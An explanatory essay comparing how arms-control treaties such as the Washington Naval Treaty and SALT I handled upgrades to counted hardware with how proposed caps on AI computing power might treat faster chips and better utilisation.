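# Do upgrades to installed hardware count as new capacity? Arms-control treaties and limits on AI compute

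## What a limit counts, and how installed hardware can change

Arms-control treaties limit things that states can add up, such as tons of warship, missile launchers or centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium). Researchers have proposed similar limits on the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI). Upgrades can make installed hardware more capable without raising the count, so the parties to any such limit have to decide whether the improvement is new capacity. A navy can rework a battleship's turrets so that the guns tilt higher and fire farther, while the ship's tonnage stays about the same. Britain and the United States quarrelled over this step in the 1920s. Similarly, a company can make the chips in a data centre run faster without adding any.

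No international cap on AI computing power appears to be in force in November 2026, so what such a cap would count is still undecided. The politics are unpromising. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that President Trump had rejected a slowdown, and that the executive who proposed one conceded that a verifiable US–China limit might not be achievable. Export controls do exist, most recently the US rule on Chinese use of AI chips in foreign data centres, described in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Most of the vocabulary for discussing limits comes from arms control, which has a much longer record.

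### Why limits count a proxy

Treaty parties fear each other's fighting power, but nobody can write fighting power into a treaty as a number. A battleship's fighting power depends on its guns, armour, speed and crew, and two admiralties would weigh these differently. So negotiators pick a proxy, something they can measure that rises and falls roughly with fighting power. At the opening of the Washington naval conference in November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed tonnage. In his speech, in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, he explained that naval experts had advised the American delegates that the tonnage of capital ships (the largest warships) was a fair measure of the relative strength of navies, and that the allowance of smaller craft could follow in proportion.

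The negotiators knew that a ton of old ship was worth less than a ton of new ship. The Aust. and N.Z. Cable Association's *Capital Ships*, a press cable sent from Washington that December, put the British allotment at 582,050 tons and the American at 525,850, and described the two as equal in value because the existing British ships were less modern. Such an allowance is accurate only for the date it is set. If Britain had then modernised the old ships, it would have kept the extra 56,200 tons even though its ships' age no longer justified them.

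In missile talks, another reason to limit a proxy was that each side had to be able to check the other. SALT I, the US–Soviet Interim Agreement of 1972, capped launchers, meaning silos in the ground and tubes in submarines. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), it limited launchers rather than missiles or warheads partly because of what the two sides could monitor. Satellite images showed how many silos there were, but little about what was inside them. The agreement held the United States to 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union to 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, and left both free to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. The unequal limits also allowed for differences in quality. A US Department of Defense history attributes the gap to the American lead in technology, including more warheads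 and more accurate delivery vehicles.

That allowance also became inadequate. A US negotiator recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that by the end of 1978 it was clear the two sides were "negotiating on the wrong things". He argued that launchers don't kill, and that the Soviets were meanwhile putting more warheads on their missiles and making them more accurate.

A limit's counting unit is what it adds up, such as tons, launchers, centrifuges or chips. Its counting rule sets how much each item adds to the total, regardless of what the item can do. New START, the US–Russian treaty of 2010, capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 and counted every nuclear-equipped heavy bomber as one warhead. According to Kristensen (2010), each bomber's maximum load was between 6 and 20 weapons, and the rule left about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads out of the total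 for the forces of the day, although none had been removed. US officials said they had wanted real numbers for the bombers, but Russia did not want inspectors in the storage bunkers at its bomber bases. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation said the United States could track the number of Russian bombers from outside, but not the number of warheads at their bases.

Two treaties can count identical hardware differently. The US State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* explains that the earlier START treaty treated a launcher as containing a missile, while New START counts a launcher as deployed only if it contains one. START also used a type rule for bombers, which attributes the same capability to every item of a type. A bomber that could carry cruise missiles counted as a fixed number of weapons (Kristensen gives ten), however many were on board.

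If a state has N items of average quality q, its strength is roughly N × q. All these limits cap N but not q, so a state that cannot have more ships has a strong reason to build better ones. Such a limit can still be useful. Kristensen judged New START to be more a verification and confidence-building treaty than a reductions treaty, but still called it an important achievement. A count is a loose proxy for strength, which probably does the least harm where quality changes slowly or where both sides improve at about the same pace.

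### Repair, reconstruction, replacement, conversion

Repair returns an item to its earlier condition, as when a dockyard renews a battleship's corroded hull plates. Reconstruction, or refit, alters an item that stays in service and is still counted as the same item. The standard example is a battleship whose guns are altered to tilt higher. Replacement removes a counted item and substitutes another, as when a navy scraps an ageing aircraft carrier and builds a new one under the same tonnage allowance.

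Conversion alters an item so that it moves into another counted category or out of the count. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* recounts that the 1922 Washington treaty let the United States, Japan and France finish some incomplete ships as aircraft carriers. Carriers had a separate limit on total tonnage. Under New START, a missile or bomber counts until its owner converts or eliminates it by the procedures in the treaty's protocol, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. Conversion therefore gives the owner room under the limit, which a refit does not.

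The classification of a piece of work can depend on the unit a limit counts. Suppose a technician swaps a dead AI chip in a server for a new one of the same model. That is a repair if the limit counts servers, but a replacement if it counts chips. If the new chip is a faster model, "repair" is hard to defend under either limit. Spare machines raise a similar problem. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they divide up their computing power, and it classifies "hot spares", which stand ready in case other machines fail, as idle compute. The total therefore includes the spares even though they do no work. A rule that left them out would give companies a reason to label a lot of hardware as spare.

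### The numbers that describe an AI chip

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI training and use, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Its basic unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The two are easy to confuse. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare FLOP to the distance a car travels and FLOP/s to its speed. The peak figure on a chip's data sheet corresponds to the car's top speed.

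Chips run below their peak speed on real workloads because they spend time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, peaks at 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, it delivers about 396 TFLOP/s. If better software raises utilisation to 50%, the chip does a quarter more work with the same data-sheet specifications.

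The number format matters because a chip can usually do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, so a speed quoted for 8-bit numbers is not comparable with one quoted for 16-bit numbers. US export rules account for this by using total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. For the H100 that is 989 × 16, or 15,824. A chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones has the same TPP in both formats. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* reports that the new US rule on foreign data centres is expected to apply above 12 million TPP, and relays an estimate that this is about 750 H100s. Dividing 12 million by 15,824 gives a similar figure, about 758.

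Three further properties decide how much of the peak a chip can use:

- **Memory** is the space on the accelerator for the model and its working data, 80 gigabytes on the H100.
- **Memory bandwidth** is the rate at which data moves between that memory and the arithmetic units. When it is too low, the arithmetic units sit idle.
- **Interconnect** is the set of links between chips. A large training run spreads over thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results, so chips with slow links between them make a poor single machine.

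Interconnect has already appeared in law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the cluster threshold in the US executive order of October 2023, which required reports on clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak.

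Most proposals add up different kinds of chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define one H100-equivalent as 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. They think memory matters too, but less than operations per second.

### Three kinds of compute cap

The quantities fit together in one line:

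operations in a training run = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A compute cap can limit different quantities. A cap on installed chips limits only their number. A cap on total operations per second limits the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each. A cap on the operations spent in one training run limits that product multiplied by the length of the run.

A hypothetical company has 10,000 H100s, with an assumed utilisation of 40%, and makes every chip twice as fast. The first limit below, on the number of chips, is invented to fit this example. The other two come from real proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveys eight proposals for AI agreements and lists strict limits of 10^19 FLOP/s in one and 10^25 FLOP in another.

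| Cap | Original chips | Chips twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 installed chips | At the ceiling | Still at the ceiling, with double the capacity |
| 10^19 FLOP/s in total | 0.99 × 10^19, just under | 1.98 × 10^19, nearly double the ceiling |
| 10^25 FLOP in one training run | Ceiling reached after 29 days | Ceiling reached after 15 days |

The upgrade counts against the speed cap but not the chip cap. To get back under the speed cap, this company would have to switch off almost half its chips. Under the training cap, the largest permitted run is the same size as before but finishes two weeks sooner. The company can now do about 25 such runs a year instead of 12, which is useful because developers find better methods partly by running experiments.

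The training cap also needs a definition of a run. Pistillo and colleagues note that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. The EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, so the same model can be under a cap by one method and over it by the other.

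Speed caps and training caps can support each other. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, so that a prohibited run on unmonitored chips would be infeasibly slow. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If the monitoring threshold counted chips, an owner could double their speed and finish in two and a half years without coming under monitoring. The draft avoids this because the H100-equivalent is a unit of speed. Sixteen H100s running at double speed would count as 32 H100-equivalents, so the cluster would be monitored.

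A limit can also apply to the share of a company's computation that goes to one purpose. Dean and Larsen would convert all of a company's chip use into H100-equivalent hours and cap the share that goes to making AI more capable, lowering it from 66% to 20% in their illustration. If every chip in the company doubled in speed, that share would stay the same, but the research would get twice the computation.

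None of these ceilings limits gains in utilisation or algorithmic efficiency. Better utilisation does not count towards a chip cap or a cap on peak speed, and under a training cap it only shortens the run. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to reach a given level of performance, is not in the formula. A compute cap is thus a proxy, as tonnage was, and Pistillo and colleagues accordingly treat training compute as a filter for closer scrutiny and want a mechanism for updating the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that ceilings would have to come down over time to keep covering the same dangerous capabilities. They also find that lower ceilings are harder to enforce, because data centres smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents are much more difficult to detect.

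## Battleship refits under the Washington Naval Treaty

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It stopped almost all battleship building for ten years, so altering existing ships became the main way for a navy to strengthen its battle line. A clause on such alterations covers weight, armour and the size and number of guns, but not how high the guns may tilt. Britain and the United States argued over that omission for the next two years.

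### Rules for replacing and rebuilding a ship

The treaty, whose text is in Harding and Hughes, is best known for its totals: 525,000 tons of capital ships each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. People at the time called the proportion between the first three figures the 5-5-3 ratio. These totals applied to "replacement tonnage", meaning the fleets that would exist once new ships had replaced old ones. The treaty also listed by name the ships already afloat that each country could keep. After a few permitted completions and scrappings, these lists would leave the United States with 525,850 tons and Britain with 558,950, both above their totals.

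A navy could replace a capital ship twenty years after its completion. It could lay the new keel after seventeen years but, with a few listed exceptions, not before November 1931. The new ship could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Once the new ship was complete, the owner had six months to make the old one unfit for war, for example by taking out the guns and the revolving parts of the turrets. It then had another year to sink the old ship or break it up. The owner also had to tell the other powers the new ship's dates, displacement and main dimensions.

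Under Chapter II, Part 3, Section I(d), a navy could rebuild a retained ship only to protect it against air and submarine attack. It could add deck armour against bombs, or bulges, which are outer compartments along the hull that absorb torpedo explosions. These additions could increase the ship's displacement by up to 3,000 tons. The navy could not alter the side armour or the "calibre, number or general type of mounting" of the main guns.

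The clause made exceptions for three countries. France and Italy could thicken their ships' armour and fit larger guns, up to 16 inches, within the same weight allowance. The treaty gives no reason, but their ships were small. The largest displaced 23,500 metric tons, compared with 32,600 tons for the American *Maryland*. Britain could finish some suspended work on the armour of the battlecruiser *Renown*.

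The treaty mentions ordinary repair only in Article XIX, which froze fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. The powers could not enlarge their repair facilities there, but they could carry on "such repair and replacement of worn-out weapons and equipment as is customary". This test is loose, because the customary replacement for a worn-out twenty-year-old gun may well be a better gun. For ships, the treaty lacked even this test and relied entirely on the word "reconstructed", which it does not define.

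### What 3,000 tons a ship added up to

The United States would keep 18 capital ships. At 3,000 tons each, the allowance came to 54,000 tons, which was 10.3% of the American total and more than the tonnage of one and a half new battleships of the largest permitted size. Britain would have 18 older ships and two new ones, so its older ships could also take on 54,000 tons. Japan's ten ships could take on 30,000 tons. If all three navies used the whole allowance, the additions would be in the ratio 5:5:2.8, so the balance between them would hardly change.

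Under the treaty's definitions, "Vessels now completed shall retain their present ratings of displacement tonnage," as measured by each country's own method. This rule seems to have kept the weight added in refits out of the count. Ships finished later were rated under a common standard, which included crew, ammunition and stores but not fuel. The rule for completed ships was probably meant to spare five navies from weighing them again, but read literally, it also fixed each old ship's rating permanently. The battleship *Texas*, rated at 27,000 tons, would have kept that rating even with 3,000 tons of added bulges and deck armour.

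The exemption mattered less than it appears to, because for the first ten years there was hardly any running total that the extra weight could exceed. A navy complied by keeping the ships on its list and building no others. The ships' rated tonnages would have become important later, when a fleet of old and new ships had to fit under 525,000 tons. The 35,000-ton limit on a single ship did not restrict refits either, because it applied only to ships that a power built or acquired. *Maryland* could therefore have used the full allowance and displaced 35,600 tons.

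The London Naval Treaty of 1930 made the matter less clear. According to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, every warship was to be rated by its displacement in the standard condition, which would count the weight added in refits. But the same article also kept the 1922 measuring rules, including the retained ratings.

A fixed allowance in tons gave the powers a definite number to argue about, as did the percentage limit that US and Soviet negotiators later put on enlarging missile silos, but tonnage was a poor measure of how much a refit improved a ship. In *Some Effects of the Washington Conference on American Naval Strategy* (Schofield, 1923), Captain Frank Schofield, a US naval planner, told the Army War College that $30 million would modernise the American capital ships and "probably double their value for war". He was arguing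 for the money, so he may have overstated the gain. Even if the gain was only half what he estimated, the ships' fighting value would have risen by 50% and their weight by no more than about a tenth.

The restriction to defensive work was also weaker than it looked. The US Navy expected to store fuel oil in its anti-torpedo bulges, which could also extend a ship's range. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an enthusiast's history, points out that thicker decks would also have helped in a long-range gun duel, because shells fired from that distance fall steeply. It adds that the delegates seem not to have realised this.

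### The quarrel over gun elevation

Most American battleships could raise their main guns only to 15 degrees, which gave them a range of roughly 20,000 yards (18 kilometres). This had been enough when gunners had to see from the ship where their shells fell. By the early 1920s aircraft could spot for the gunners, and Schofield put the range of effective fire at more than 30,000 yards. Only the five newest of the 18 American ships could shoot that far. In November 1922 the General Board, the Navy's senior advisory body, recommended altering the others so that their guns could be raised to 30 degrees.

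The officers who asked Congress for the money relied heavily on claims about what Britain was doing. According to a December 1922 cable in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive, they warned a Senate committee that the British fleet's guns would reach 30,000 yards when its modernisation was complete, against 20,000 for the American fleet. Later that month Secretary of State Hughes said in a speech at New Haven that Britain had already increased the elevation of its turret guns in a considerable number of ships. Navy Secretary Edwin Denby made the same claim to a House committee in January. On 4 March 1923 Congress voted $6.5 million to begin work on the 13 older battleships.

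The claim was false. The British ambassador, Sir Auckland Geddes, protested the next day and denied that Britain had increased the elevation of any guns. He added that the American naval attaché in London had known this since 5 January, more than two weeks before Denby testified. Hughes corrected himself on 20 March, explaining that he had relied on specific information from the Navy Department. Papers Past's *Naval Gun Elevations* reprints his statement. New Zealand Herald's *Limitation of Navies* (1923) also carried the British assurance that no capital ship's gun elevation had been increased since the ship first entered service.

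The treaty's reporting rules may have made such a mistake more likely. A power had to announce a replacement ship and give its particulars, but did not have to announce a refit. The Americans therefore had to find out for themselves what was happening in British dockyards, and the Navy Department passed on incorrect information while asking for money to match the supposed improvement.

The Navy then argued that Britain had the longer range anyway. An official told reporters that a fleet's battle range is that of its shortest-ranged ship, and that the British led by 3,000 yards on this measure. In 1924 Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the Assistant Secretary of the Navy, gave Congress a fuller comparison, which Time printed, of how many battleships on each side could fire at a given distance.

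| Range in yards | British ships | US ships |
|---|---|---|
| 21,000 | 20 | 18 |
| 22,000 | 20 | 12 |
| 23,000 | 20 | 10 |
| 24,000 | 13 | 10 |

The two fleets had nearly equal numbers of ships in action at 21,000 yards, but at 23,000 the British had twice as many as the Americans. The British ships were generally faster, so they might have been able to keep the fight at that distance. The table stops at 24,000 yards, however, and beyond that the comparison probably favoured the Americans. In the Navy's own corrected figures, five American ships had a range of 30,000 yards, and most of the British fleet fell well short of that. Schofield still told his audience in September 1923, six months after the correction, that the British advantage grew at longer ranges, which is hard to reconcile with the figures.

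Officials lowered their estimate of the gap in gun range from 10,000 yards in December 1922 to 3,000 the following spring and about 1,500 by January 1925, although neither navy had increased the elevation of its guns in the meantime. The first figure was based on a British programme that did not exist. An April 1923 cable in Papers Past reported the view that the disparity was real but had been "greatly exaggerated".

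Schofield offered a better argument for the work, which did not depend on Britain. He said the ships should be measured against what they were capable of, regardless of what other navies had done. He estimated that increasing the guns' elevation would make the American fleet 200% more effective beyond 20,000 yards, for less than a sixth of the price of one new battleship.

The American Navy and State Departments disagreed. The Evening Post's *Gun Elevations* (1923) reported in June that the Navy still wanted to alter the 13 ships, but preferred to wait until after a conference with the other signatories. Secretary of State Hughes did not think the treaty prohibited the work, but he thought other countries would copy it, which would go against the spirit of the treaty.

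The British government was slow to follow up Geddes's first protest. In May 1923, according to Hansard (1923), the record of the British Parliament, Commander Bellairs told the House of Commons that America and Japan had both voted large sums for higher gun elevation. He asked the government to make friendly representations to both countries, and it replied that it was not considering doing so. The American plan came up again that December, and Papers Past's *United States Navy* (1923) reported that legal experts disagreed about the relevant clauses.

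Britain sent Washington a second protest in February 1924. In July a minister confirmed in Hansard (1924) that the government had protested to the United States and was now protesting to Japan. American officials meant to study the subject carefully before replying, according to Papers Past's *Naval Armaments*. The same cable mentioned an American argument that many British warships already had ranges comparable to those the US Navy wanted. The Press' *Gun Elevations* (1924) reported that by December the administration was refusing to discuss the subject with Britain until Congress decided whether to pay for the work.

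### A major alteration or a minor one

In January 1925, Hughes set out the legal positions in a letter to the House Naval Affairs Committee, which King Country Chronicle's *Washington Arms Treaty* (1925) summarised. Britain considered the work a major alteration, which the treaty prohibited, while Japan considered it a minor one, which the treaty allowed. Hughes agreed with Japan, but warned that the work might revive the naval competition that the United States wanted to end.

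The wording gives each side some support. A turret altered to raise its guns to 30 degrees still has the same number of the same guns. It is less clear that it has the same "general type of mounting", but the word "general" suggests that the negotiators meant to allow smaller changes. This favours the American reading. The British had a stronger case in the opening words of the clause, which allowed a navy to reconstruct a ship only to protect it from aircraft and submarines, since a longer firing range against other battleships gives no such protection. In the protest of February 1924, the British argued that the work would change mountings and turrets so extensively that it amounted to reconstruction.

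The disagreement was largely about how much work counts as a reconstruction. Raising the guns was a small job by cost. Congress had voted $500,000 a ship, which by Schofield's comparison was less than 1.3% of the price of a new battleship. It was a large job by its effect on the fleet, because the number of American ships able to fire at extreme range would rise from five to 18. The treaty did not specify which measure to use, so Britain could call the alteration major and Japan could call it minor without either being wrong.

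Britain's position would look stronger if it had applied the same test to engines. Six of the American battleships still burned coal, and the Navy wanted to convert them to oil so they could steam farther and sustain higher speeds. Like increasing gun elevation, fitting new boilers does not protect a ship from aircraft or submarines, and it is heavy dockyard work. The question that the minister answered in July 1924 also covered spending to increase a ship's radius of action, so Britain seems to have raised the point, but it did not press the matter. The General Board dismissed the objection in April 1924 as a tortured interpretation of the word "reconstruction", and Congress approved the conversions that December.

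The boilers also show how repair can turn into improvement. The boilers on four old battleships had deteriorated through long use, and one of the ships, *Florida*, had spent 316 days in dockyards over two years, according to the letter in Time. Replacing the worn boilers with identical ones would have been a repair, but once they had to come out, it made little sense to install coal-burning ones again. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Great Britain* (1924) described the fleet commander's complaint that his battleships could not manoeuvre together at more than 10 knots because the Navy did not keep them in proper repair. He also wanted new machinery and higher gun elevation for 13 of them, so repairs and improvements were competing for the same budget.

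If Bellairs was right that Japan had voted money for the same alteration, Japan had its own interest in supporting the American reading. The treaty provided no court or commission that could choose between the readings. The retired Rear-Admiral W. L. Rodgers concluded in Papers Past's *Naval Affairs* (1924) that American judgment on the point was as authoritative as British judgment, and that the United States need only insist on its rights.

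The day after newspapers reported Hughes's letter, President Coolidge told journalists that he opposed raising the guns whether or not the United States had a technical right to do it (Coolidge 1925, *Excerpts of the President's News Conference*). He thought that arms limitation depended more on public support than on the treaty, and that people would take the work as a sign that the policy was breaking down. He also expected the ships to become obsolete soon. He did not consider the $8 million cost large.

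Schofield had already argued the opposing view, that the treaty ended competition only in certain specified areas and that everyone at the conference had expected each power to go on improving its navy. The text mostly supports him, since it limits particular quantities and doesn't commit the powers to keep their fleets equally strong. But Coolidge was predicting how other countries and American voters would react, and a correct reading of the text could not refute that prediction.

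### What the 5-5-3 ratio measured

The new Navy Secretary, Curtis Wilbur, had to defend the ratio before the House committee the same week. According to Papers Past's *The American Navy*, he testified that the two navies were equal in tonnage, although American capital ships were about two knots slower than British ones and had a shorter range. Representative Britten asked how the ships could then be equal. Wilbur replied that the 5-5-3 ratio applied to tonnage, and that fighting ability depended on too many factors for anyone to know the relative strength of two fleets before they met in battle. He declined to say whether the American navy equaled Britain's overall.

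Roosevelt had been more willing to guess. In his 1924 letter, he wrote that no mathematical ratio could cover all the factors, but that if Britain was a 5 and Japan a 3, the United States was about a 4. He was answering W. D. Shearer, a former naval expert who thought the country had neglected its fleet and rated it a 1. By tonnage, the treaty's measure, the United States was a 5, so even the Navy Department's own estimate put it lower. The disagreement over ratings was one reason the refit dispute was hard to settle. Officers who wanted the guns raised said they were restoring the equality the treaty had promised, but by tonnage the United States had never lost it.

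Some of the difference was also deliberate. Wilbur explained that the Americans had built slower ships to put the weight into armour and guns. If a navy may catch up wherever it is behind and keep its advantage wherever it leads, a series of individually reasonable refits will make it much stronger than it was at the start. By the same logic, a British admiral could have asked for faster American ships to count in Britain's favour.

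### When the guns went up

Wilbur told the committee that he could not recommend the gun programme because of the administration's economy policy. The Navy published a pamphlet supporting the programme that spring, but it remained postponed, and in the summer of 1927 the guns of the older battleships still could not elevate beyond 15 degrees.

Congress meanwhile paid for the less controversial work. In December 1924 it authorised oil-burning machinery and protection against aircraft and torpedoes for the six oldest battleships. It then approved modernising *Oklahoma* and *Nevada* in March 1927, *Pennsylvania* and *Arizona* in February 1929, and *New Mexico*, *Idaho* and *Mississippi* in February 1931. By the usual accounts, these seven refits raised the maximum elevation of the ships' main guns to 30 degrees. The first of the seven returned to service around 1929 or 1930, about seven years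 after the General Board had asked for the change. These seven ships and the six converted to oil are the original 13.

Naval Gazing gives the opposite account, in which the Americans first read the treaty as a ban, the British disagreed, and the Americans later followed the British. The British protests and Hughes's letter contradict this account for 1923 to 1925.

Article XXI of the treaty required the United States to arrange a conference of all the powers after the treaty had been in force for eight years, to consider what changes "possible technical and scientific developments" might require. The treaty took effect in August 1923, so the review was not due until August 1931, although aircraft spotting had already made the old gun ranges inadequate by 1922. The same article let any power request an earlier conference if a change of circumstances materially affected its naval security,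 which resembles what US naval officials wanted in June 1923. But any amendment needed mutual agreement, so Britain could have blocked permission to raise the guns. The Americans also had little reason to request permission, because they believed they already had it.

The powers met in London in 1930, ahead of the scheduled review, and signed a new treaty whose provisions on capital ships do not mention gun elevation. The United States, Britain and Japan gave up their right to start replacement ships from 1931 to 1936, and all the signatories could keep an old ship past its scrapping date until its replacement was ready. This made refits more valuable, because an old battleship would now stay in service several years longer. The treaty also explicitly prohibited one kind of refit, the fitting of a landing deck to a capital ship that existed on 1 April 1930.

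### The American carriers and the Italian battleships

The United States also applied the 3,000-ton allowance to two aircraft carriers, a use the negotiators had probably not expected. Article IX limited most carriers to 27,000 tons but let each power build two of up to 33,000 tons. The United States used this exception to convert two unfinished battlecruisers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. According to Naval Gazing, they could not be made into effective carriers within 33,000 tons. The United States therefore took the position that the extra 3,000 tons for protection against air and submarine attack applied to these ships too. For nearly their whole careers, they were officially listed at 33,000 tons but actually displaced 36,000.

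This claim was more doubtful than the one about the guns. The reconstruction clause does mention aircraft carriers, which helps the American case. But it covers ships that a power had "retained" and lets the owner add protection to "existing tonnage", and *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were still under construction in 1922. Article VIII separates carrier tonnage "in existence" from tonnage that was "building", so the negotiators knew how to include unfinished ships when they wanted to. The rule on ratings also weakens the claim, because a ship finished after the treaty was to be rated at its actual standard displacement, which for these two would have been 36,000 tons each.

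The treaty allowed the United States 135,000 tons of carriers in total. Counting the two ships at 33,000 tons each left 69,000 tons for others, while counting them at 36,000 tons each would have left 63,000. The United States thus gained 6,000 tons for new carriers from an allowance meant for adding armour to old ships.

Italy tested the clause by rebuilding two battleships from before the First World War, *Conte di Cavour* and *Giulio Cesare*, between 1933 and 1937. Each was rated at 22,500 metric tons. By the figures usually given, the changes were drastic. The dockyards removed the middle turret, which reduced the main guns from thirteen to ten, and bored out the remaining guns from 305 to 320 millimetres. They also lengthened the hull by about ten metres and installed new engines, which raised the speed from about 21 knots to 27 or more.

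The Italian exception covered part of this. It allowed larger guns, and 320 millimetres was well below the limit of 406. It also allowed thicker armour, within the 3,000 tons (3,048 metric tons) that every old ship could add. But the clause barred any change in the number of guns, including a reduction, and the exception did not mention engines or hull length. The Americans could argue that the new boilers in their oil conversions fell short of reconstruction, but nobody could plausibly say that about a battleship with a longer hull, new engines and a different arrangement of turrets. If Britain's reading of 1924 was correct, the *Cavour* refit was a much clearer violation than increasing the elevation of an American ship's guns.

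Instead of rebuilding old battleships, Italy could lawfully have built new ones. The Washington treaty let it lay down new battleships in 1927 and 1929, despite the general halt, and the London treaty preserved that right. But a new ship would have counted at its full standard displacement, and Italy would have had to report the ship's particulars and scrap an old one in return. A rebuilt *Cavour* kept its name and its place on the list, and under the sentence on present ratings it could still count as 22,500 metric tons.

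## New missiles in old silos under SALT I and SALT II

Fifty years after the Washington treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop building launchers for land-based missiles, but each could still put better missiles in the launchers it had. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), the part of SALT I that limited offensive weapons, took effect that October and was to last five years. It covered intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can fly more than about 5,500 kilometres, and missiles launched from submarines.

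### Why the agreement counted launchers

The agreement gives no number for land-based missiles. Article I bars both sides from starting to build new fixed launchers after 1 July 1972. The unequal totals usually quoted for silos are what the two countries had built or begun by then. The Soviet figure was an estimate, according to *Interim Agreement*, the Aerospace Corporation's introduction to the text.

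Satellites were well suited to monitoring a ban on digging new silos, but the two sides still disputed what some silos were for. In 1973 American intelligence found the Soviet Union building about 150 silos of a new design in its missile fields. The Soviets said these were control posts, although they reportedly had the blow-away doors and suspension equipment of a launcher. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that the United States closed the matter only in early 1977, after deciding that the silos were control posts.

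The United States had its own reason not to count warheads, apart from the difficulty of monitoring them. It was fitting its Minuteman III missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), separate warheads that one missile can send to different targets. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from that May, projected that this would raise the Minuteman force from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100 without any more launchers. By the usual account, the two governments had discussed a ban on MIRVs in 1970, but each proposed terms that would have restricted its own program little. The United States wanted to stop flight tests, which the Soviet Union had not yet begun, while the Soviet Union wanted to stop production and deployment, which satellites could not check.

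Article IV of the agreement allows "modernization and replacement" of missiles and launchers. The main exception is in Article II, which bars both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs, or for old types deployed before 1964, into launchers for modern heavy ones. The Americans were mainly worried about the missile known in the West as the SS-9, then the largest Soviet missile. Since the agreement counts silos, putting a new missile in an old silo is a refit of a counted item, even though the whole missile is replaced. Whether the refit was legal depended on whether the missiles counted as "light" or "heavy", terms the agreement does not define.

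For submarines, the negotiators did count one kind of upgrade. The Soviet Union could go from 740 launch tubes on nuclear-powered submarines to 950 only by dismantling an older launcher for each new one. It also had 60 or 70 missiles on old diesel-powered boats. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations* records that in Moscow on 25 May 1972, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, offered to leave these old missiles out of the total but count any modern missile on those boats against the 950. The protocol signed the next day contains this rule, but the agreement has no such rule for silos.

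### The size of a silo

The Americans wanted to limit silo size to keep heavy missiles out of light-missile silos. "You cannot put large missiles into small holes," the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev replied irritably on 23 May (Aftergood, 2010, *SALT and the Classic Era of Arms Control*).

Two days later the negotiators came close to allowing no enlargement at all. Kissinger opened the meeting by accepting a Soviet text that said the size of silos would not be increased. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko then offered to make it "substantially increased", which he called a concession. Kissinger protested that Gromyko was backing away from an agreed position, and asked whether he would accept 10 to 15 percent. Late that night Leonid Smirnov, a senior Soviet official, objected that this figure was too exact and asked what they would do about a silo that grew by 15½ percent. Kissinger replied that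 the United States had not even insisted on a limit on volume, though the two sides had discussed one.

On 26 May the heads of the two delegations recorded their understanding that an increase would not be "greater than 10-15 percent of the present dimensions". The range left the exact limit unclear, although in practice people treated it as 15 percent. The word "dimensions" caused more trouble, because the same percentage adds very different amounts of space depending on whether builders apply it to the diameter, the depth or both. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume is proportional to its depth multiplied by the square of its diameter.

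| Enlargement | Volume compared with the original | Added volume |
|---|---|---|
| 15% deeper | 1.15 | 15% |
| 15% wider | 1.15² = 1.32 | 32% |
| 10% wider and deeper | 1.10³ = 1.33 | 33% |
| 15% wider and deeper | 1.15³ = 1.52 | 52% |

The Heritage Foundation's 1978 paper says that a 15 percent increase in either dimension alone would increase a silo's volume by nearly 30 percent, which is about right for the diameter but double the true figure for the depth. It also quotes Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation, who told Congress in 1972 that the negotiating history allowed a 15 percent increase in only one dimension, or possibly in a combination of the two.

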